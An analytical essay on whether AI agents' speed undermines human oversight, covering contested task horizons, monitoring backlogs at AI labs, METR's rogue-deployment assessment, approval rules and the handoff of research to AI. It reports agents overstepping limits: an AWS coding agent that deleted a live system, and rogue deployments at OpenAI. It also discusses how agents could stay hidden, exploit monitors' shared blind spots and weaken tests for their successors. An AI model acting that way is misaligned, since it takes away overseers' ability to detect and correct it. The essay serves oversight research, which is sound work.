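Speed helps less when later steps in a plan depend on judgements made much earlier. Early StarCraft programs could control dozens of units at once, but that couldn't make up for poor strategy. *Orak* (2025) tested language models on StarCraft without pausing the game. At the original hard level, every model scored zero. At an easier level, all of them had perfect scores when the game paused, but only GPT-4o kept its perfect score in real time. It did better than the smaller GPT-4o-mini despite taking longer per step (27.2 seconds, compared with 19.6).

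Staying hidden can slow an agent considerably. If the fast agent in the example slows to twice human speed to avoid attention, and the defenders make a revision every eight hours, it faces two revisions. The task then requires 44 hours of work at human speed, which takes the agent 22 hours instead of two hours. Agents are also weaker at tasks that need stealth, as METR found.

An agent also can't speed up steps that depend on the outside world. Suppose a bank holds a transfer for three days halfway through the 40-hour plan. The fast agent does the first 20 hours of work in one hour, then waits 72 hours while the defenders make nine revisions. Those revisions raise the total work to 58 hours, and the plan takes about 75 hours instead of two. Making the agent ten times faster again would save less than three hours. Its success depends mainly on whether it can repair a damaged plan and whether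 anyone notices it during the wait.

Long waits also give defenders time to learn. A human team that has watched an intruder for three days can choose changes that set the intruder back far more than two hours. The example leaves this out, so it probably makes slow plans look easier than they are.

### What a time-horizon score leaves out

The tasks behind METR's scores mostly stay the same while the agent works. For example, nobody changes the passwords halfway through. A time horizon therefore measures how much work an agent can handle without an opponent. It doesn't measure clock time, how much of the agent's work an opponent's changes would destroy, or how well the agent would recover.

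To measure speed and task length together, researchers would give an agent the same plan several times, with a different interval between revisions each time. They would record whether the agent succeeded, how long it took, how much work each revision destroyed and whether the defenders noticed the agent. Skilled people would attempt the plan under the same revisions, so that researchers could also express the repairs in hours of human work.

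An agent's contested horizon could be defined as the longest plan it completes half the time when defenders revise their defenses at a given interval. Suppose an agent can handle 40 hours of work in total, including repairs, and each revision destroys two hours of work. At human speed, with a revision every eight hours, its contested horizon would be 32 hours. At 20 times human speed, the horizon would be the full 40 hours, but it would fall to 18 if the defenders revised every ten minutes.

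Existing studies cover parts of this measurement. Aggarwal and Welleck run the same task at several speeds. Tang and colleagues also use a clock that advances one second for every 64 tokens (pieces of text) a model generates, so that faster computers don't affect the result. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of tasks when the clock paused, 30% on the token clock and 14% in real time. This suggests that most of the drop came from how much text the model generated before acting, and a smaller part from how quickly the computers ran it.

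An opponent who adapts is harder to include in a test, because no two runs would be the same and researchers couldn't easily compare agents. They could first test every agent against the same fixed schedule of revisions, then repeat the test with human defenders who choose their own changes. The second test would be expensive, since a single 40-hour plan at human speed would need defenders on duty for several days.

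## The argument from speed to loss of control

In the contests described so far, a fast agent could win at most some companies' data or control of their networks. Some researchers think speed also threatens people's ability to correct AI systems at all. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". By that definition, OpenAI didn't lose control in July 2026, because it eventually shut the agents down.

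AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (2024) gives a general version of the concern. (X-risk means existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future.) People need time to notice a problem, understand it and choose a response. If AI makes events move too quickly for that, people no longer play a meaningful part in what happens, and the results are likely to be bad for them.

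AI Impacts compares this to stopping a car. A driver going 108 kilometres an hour who takes a second and a half to react travels 45 metres before touching the brake, and better brakes can't shorten that distance.

Applied to AI agents, the argument goes like this:

1. AI agents complete decision cycles much faster than people.
2. At that pace, they can finish some permanently harmful plans before people respond.
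3. People can't shorten their response enough to catch up.
4. Machines could respond fast enough, but handing the response to them doesn't restore human control.
5. So people lose the ability to correct what happens.

Whether agents are much faster than people depends on the work. People were quicker than language models in real-time games, but the agents in Unit 42's ten-hour intrusion probably worked at least eight times as fast as people. In Keep the Future Human's *Executive summary* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre suggests that future superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than people, could run hundreds of times faster than we do.

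The conclusion follows only if some of the plans that people can't stop in time also prevent them from correcting things afterwards. One stolen database shows that people can be too late, but the victim can still change its passwords, rebuild its machines and shut out the agent.

### The slow chief executive

Aguirre illustrates the problem with an analogy in *Control Inversion* (2025). A human chief executive runs a growing company but experiences time at a fiftieth of the company's rate. While he sleeps for eight hours, the company does 400 hours of work, or ten 40-hour weeks. If he thinks about a question for an hour, his staff wait 50 hours for the answer.

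In *Import AI 435*, Clark (2025) describes how the staff then find well-meaning ways to work around the chief executive. The company gradually takes over his decisions so that it can run at its own speed, without anyone having to be disloyal. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, finds the analogy "quite persuasive".

There is already some pressure of this kind inside AI companies. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, cite a figure from Anthropic that sessions with its model Claude spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person. If so, an infinitely fast model would shorten a session by only a fifth, while removing the waits would make it five times as fast. A company that wants more speed therefore gains far more by taking people out of the process than by buying faster computers. (The 80% may include sessions that people left open while doing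 something else, in which case the gain would be smaller.)

But people already control organisations whose daily work they can't follow. A company's board may meet only six times a year, yet it can dismiss the chief executive and reserve the largest decisions for itself. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control of details without losing control of what they care about most, such as a reliable food supply. They might even keep that control without directly controlling the AI.

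A board can do this because it gets reports it understands, from managers who work at human speed and can go to prison for fraud. Besides being slow, Aguirre's chief executive can take in only a little of the information his company produces, and its goals drift away from his. If the staff shared his goals and reported clearly, he could probably still set the company's direction, though he would have to delegate nearly everything else.

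Aguirre argues that the gap in speed, complexity and depth of thought between humans and a superintelligent system would make human control impossible or meaningless, even if the system had exactly the right goals. Studying today's agents can't settle whether he is right, because people can still understand many of the agents' mistakes once they look at them.

### Plans that have to wait

An agent's speed shortens only the parts of a plan that the agent does itself. Factories need time to build things, banks hold transfers, and people take days to agree to a request. Amdahl's law, which limits the gain from adding more agents, limits the gain from making one agent faster in the same way. Suppose that at human speed a plan spends a share w of its duration waiting on the outside world, and an agent works k times as fast as a person. The plan then takes this fraction of its original time:

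w + (1 − w)/k

If half of a plan's time is spent waiting, w is 0.5, and even an infinitely fast agent only halves the total time. The table shows how long an agent would take to carry out a plan that would take people 40 days.

| Share of the plan spent waiting | 10 times human speed | 50 times human speed | Infinite speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.4 days | 1.2 days | 0.4 days |
| 10% | 7.6 days | 4.7 days | 4 days |
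| 50% | 22 days | 20.4 days | 20 days |
| 90% | 36.4 days | 36.1 days | 36 days |

Nearly halving the time can still decide the outcome. Defenders who need 30 days to respond would stop the 40-day human plan but not the agent's 22-day version. But waiting usually involves someone outside the plan, such as a bank clerk or a supplier, who may notice that something is wrong.

The objection has a bigger problem, which is that an attacker can choose plans that involve little waiting, so the typical human plan is a poor guide. Copying data and deleting files need nobody else's consent. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) mentions a December 2025 case at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. A coding agent assigned a routine bug fix chose to delete and rebuild the live system as the most efficient solution, causing a 13-hour outage. The account is brief and second-hand,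 but it describes damage of a kind that an agent can do without waiting for anyone.

The outage was also temporary. To leave people permanently unable to correct AI systems, agents would probably have to wait much longer than they would for theft or deletion, because they would need computers, electricity and money that people control. The step from "agents can do harm before we respond" to "we lose control" is therefore the weakest part of the argument, at least for a sudden attack. That step is stronger if people willingly hand over those resources because the agents are useful.

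### How much faster people could respond

Barrett and colleagues start from STAMP, a method safety engineers use to study accidents. It treats an organisation or machine as a control system, in which a controller tries to keep a process within safe limits. They look for causes of failure in the controller's rules and its picture of the process, as well as in sensors, actuators (the parts that carry out decisions) and delays. Such a system can become dangerous even if every part works as intended. For example, a person may respond correctly to an accurate alarm and use a working off switch, but do so an hour too late.

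Much of the delay in stopping an agent can come after a person has started reviewing its behaviour. Pistillo and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research cite an incident that OpenAI disclosed. The company's monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run ended two and a half hours after the review began, which was nearly nine tenths of the total response time. If staff had paused the run within 30 minutes of starting the review, the total would have been about 48 minutes.

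That kind of delay comes largely from rules and tools, so companies can shorten it. The amount of agent activity is a harder limit to overcome. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week on the company's most-used internal platform, and that people review about 50 of them. Since the monitors flag only one or two records in every thousand, people review at most about one record in a million. OpenAI's system escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of agents' coding sessions for review.

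These percentages don't show how much the companies miss. Reviewing one record in a million may be enough if automated monitors pass on every serious case, but if they miss the serious cases, even one in a thousand, chosen at random, probably isn't. People couldn't read everything in any case. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on one mathematical result, and Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person would need 3,500 to 4,500 years of full-time reading to get through what the agents wrote.

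Nobody had to read it all to check the result, because a computer could verify the proof. Checking what an agent produced is often much easier than following how it got there. But a correct proof doesn't show whether any of the 10,000 agents did something it shouldn't have along the way. To find that out, someone or something has to examine their actions.

An emergency makes the backlog worse. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that if an incident produced 5,000 flags and people could process 50 a week, clearing them would take 100 weeks, though they acknowledge that staff would work faster in an emergency. Staff also don't need to read all 5,000 flags before acting, just as Knight Capital didn't need to find its fault before disconnecting the server. They could stop the agents after the first few serious flags and read the rest later, if they have the authority and a working way to stop them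 all.

### Agents that face an active investigation

The best independent evidence on whether people could still stop misbehaving agents comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR then assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission.

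METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. But they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, and no rogue deployment would have survived a high-priority effort to shut it down. So in early 2026, people could still correct this kind of problem once they made it a priority, even though the agents were faster.

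Stopping fast AI agents depends on people making a concerted effort. The July incident came after METR's assessment and fits its conclusion fairly well, since OpenAI stopped most of the activity within days of understanding what was happening. Speed helped the agents most before anyone made the investigation a priority.

METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months, so its conclusion may not hold for the models of late 2026, when it tentatively planned a similar assessment. The process also depended on the companies' goodwill. Any of them could have left quietly before approving the release of its private information, and they could remove details from the published version. METR says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions.

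### Approval in advance and slower agents

Drivers allow for their reaction time by keeping their distance and obeying speed limits, rather than by learning to react faster. People can deal with fast agents in similar ways, by making some decisions before the agent acts and by slowing it down.

It doesn't matter how long a person takes to respond if the agent needs their approval for any irreversible action and can't get around that rule. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, recommends different rules for reversible and irreversible actions. Repairing a flaw in an isolated computer system, for example, calls for less human involvement than choosing whom to kill.

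Aguirre proposes slowing AI down more generally. Besides limiting the computing power used to train AI, he wants hard caps on the computing power that runs it, so that it can't operate too quickly. Laws would enforce the caps, along with security features built into specialised chips. He considers this practical because only a few companies make the chips.

Defenders need to slow an agent by a factor equal to their response time divided by the agent's time to harm. If they take 28 hours to respond, as the Dutch institute did, they would have to slow a one-hour attack by a factor of at least 28. If they cut their response time to three hours, a factor of a little over three would be enough. The network also changes more before a slower agent finishes, as in the 40-hour plan.

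Slowing everything is expensive, because most of what agents do is harmless. Suppose an agent has 1,000 actions to take at ten seconds each, and ten of them are irreversible:

| Rule | Time to finish |
|---|---|
| No restriction | 2.8 hours |
| 15 minutes for a person to approve each of the ten actions | 5.3 hours |
| Everything 28 times slower | 78 hours |

Requiring human approval only for irreversible actions delays an agent much less than a general speed limit, but someone has to know which actions are irreversible. Sometimes no single action is irreversible. For example, an agent could make a hundred small changes that together would leave a company unable to run without it, even though people could undo each one. A general speed limit gives people time to notice such a pattern, while approval of single actions doesn't.

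Both methods also work only on agents that someone can restrict, so a bank can slow its own agents but not an attacker's. The Cipher Brief piece argues that if an adversary removes people from its decisions and we don't, the adversary will be orders of magnitude faster. The adversary's decisions would be that much faster, but often its whole plan would not be, because its agents also have to wait on the outside world.

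### Approval without time to judge

Requiring a person's approval doesn't help if the person has no time to think. The Cipher Brief piece describes Israel's use of Lavender, an AI system that produced lists of targets in Gaza. According to the reporting it relies on, by +972 Magazine and Local Call, junior operators faced extreme pressure to strike targets quickly and approved lists they could not meaningfully check.

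Suppose a reviewer has twenty seconds for each target. He can review 180 an hour, but he has time only to see whether each looks like the kind of target he expects. He can't examine the phone records, images and movements that led the system to choose it. If the system is wrong about one target in twenty, nine of the 180 are mistakes, and he will catch only the obvious ones. To spend ten minutes on each target, the military would need 30 reviewers to keep the same pace, or would have to slow to six targets an hour with one.

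The Cipher Brief piece argues that a reviewer who repeats the AI's work defeats much of the purpose of using AI, while one who doesn't repeat it adds little. This overlooks cases where checking is much easier than doing the work. A clerk can make one phone call to confirm that a supplier changed its bank account, however long the AI spent preparing the payment. The dilemma is much more serious for targeting, because there may be no quick way to find out whether the AI is right. The author accepts that a quick check can still catch obvious errors.

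The worst case is a reviewer who approves nearly everything. The system is then slower than a fully automatic one but hardly any safer, and the reviewer takes the blame for decisions he didn't really make. The Cipher Brief piece recommends slowing the system or narrowing its task until someone can properly review the results. If nobody will do either, it favors admitting that the machine is deciding and designing the safeguards accordingly.

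People also approve things they haven't judged for reasons other than hurry. The same piece describes a Microsoft programme in which engineers in China maintained US government computer systems, and "digital escorts" in the United States made the code changes for them. The escorts were less skilled than the engineers and often didn't understand the changes, so extra time wouldn't have helped much. Bollinger and colleagues, who interviewed 14 specialists in security and AI, found that people also become less critical of an agent once it has proved useful. They lose track of what it has done and gradually let it make decisions they never meant to hand over.

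Companies can measure whether their reviewers are paying attention. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting known faults in agents' work and counting how many get past both the AI monitors and the people. US airport security does something similar by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto the screens of staff who check baggage. AI companies have tested their automated monitors this way, but none had published a comparable test of its human reviewers. People may try harder when they suspect a test, so the results would probably overstate their everyday performance.

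### Defence at machine speed

AI can also speed up detection and response, and AI Impacts lists this among the main counterarguments. A defending system that cuts off an account within a second is fast enough for every attack described so far, if it recognises the attack.

False alarms limit how far companies can rely on automatic stops. If each of the 100,000 flags a week at Anthropic automatically stopped an agent, the company would stop about ten agents a minute, most of them presumably doing nothing seriously wrong. It could stop only the most suspicious agents, but then a harmful agent that looked slightly less suspicious would keep running.

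Using several monitors helps only if they make different mistakes. Two monitors that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if their mistakes are independent, but still 10% if they have exactly the same blind spots. Pistillo and colleagues warn that AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they watch. This is a particular concern when both run on the same model or on models with similar training. Coverage also has gaps. OpenAI, for instance, says its monitoring covers "most" deployment settings.

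If a defending AI disconnects a hospital's network at night, people have to decide whether to trust that it stopped an attack. They may not be able to check for hours, and by then the AI will have made many more decisions. On the orientation reading of Boyd, a fast defender that has misunderstood the situation does more damage than a slow one.

Whether machine defence means a loss of human control depends on how the machine decides. The Chicago exchange kept control of its market when its computers paused trading for five seconds in 2010, because people had written the rule, could predict what it would do and could change it the next day. This fits Chin and colleagues' definition, since the rule served a goal that people had set.

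A defender that invents its own responses, for reasons people can't check, is much closer to what the argument describes. OpenAI's planned automatic shutdown falls in between, since people decide how to respond to a severe case but an AI monitor helps judge which cases are severe. The claim that machines can't restore human control is therefore too strong as a general rule. It becomes more plausible as defenders face attacks nobody anticipated and need more freedom to respond.

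### Handing over work inside AI companies

Much of the argument so far assumes that an agent attacks and people try to stop it. The example of the slow chief executive suggests that people could also give up control one task at a time, because waiting for them slows the work too much. Pistillo and colleagues call this "Handoff" when it happens in AI research. They distinguish between handing over the research work, the review of that work and the decisions about it.

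Automation of AI development has gone furthest in the work itself, followed by review and then decisions. By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems. AI monitors now examine most of the activity, and people see a tiny fraction. People still set the main research directions and approve steps such as releasing a model. Pistillo and colleagues conclude from the companies' own statements that AI could be running the whole process without people between 2027 and 2028.

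One fear is a cycle in which agents with the wrong goals help train their successors, pass those goals on and weaken the tests that should reveal the problem. No single step would need to be too fast for a security team to stop. The harm would build up because people had stopped looking closely, and each generation would be more capable than the last.

In this part of their paper, Pistillo and colleagues are warning about the future, and companies can still choose which decisions to leave to people. The figures also come from the companies, which choose what to publish and measure it in different ways. The researchers want governments to require comparable reports, including the time from an agent's action to a flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to a remedy. If those times grew during an incident, governments would know that the reviewers were falling behind.

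*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on who has the authority to stop an AI system. It argues that people have control only while they can still change the outcome. A supervisor who finishes inspecting a model after a newer one has replaced it has formal authority but can change little. At OpenAI, about two months passed between the first signs in May and the July audit that revealed their significance. The paper calls for companies to measure such gaps.

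They also want AI companies to publish two times for each new generation of models. The time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The time to check is how long an independent team with full access needs to complete a review whose scope is fixed in advance. An independent body would define what counts as complete. Suppose a company finishes a new model every three months, and a single team checks them one at a time, taking four months for each. The team would finish checking the first model four months after that model was completed, but the delay would grow to five months for the second and six for the third. By then, the company would have finished its fifth model.

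Rosenbacke and colleagues call the unfinished work "review debt". In this example, a second team would stop the delay from growing, but each report would still arrive a month after the next model was ready. Earlier access could help, as could a rule requiring the company to complete certain checks before it starts the next model. Rosenbacke and colleagues don't claim that checking must always be quicker than building, and they accept that a long review can still be bad.

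In a 2021 passage quoted by AI Impacts, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that researchers and governments have less time to act on the first serious warnings if highly capable agents arrive soon after them. Speed here means how quickly more capable agents arrive, not how many actions an agent takes per minute. An agent that works at human pace could still cause this problem if companies replaced it before anyone understood it.

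Rosenbacke and colleagues see building faster than anyone can check as a choice, not a limit set by science. Pausing alone is difficult for a company because it may lose its lead while its rivals continue. At first, they therefore ask companies only to record their decisions, name who has powers such as stopping a release, and publish the two times and their own rule on which checks must come before the next step. A contract would later give an outside supervisor the power to enforce the rule, and eventually a law would make the arrangement permanent.
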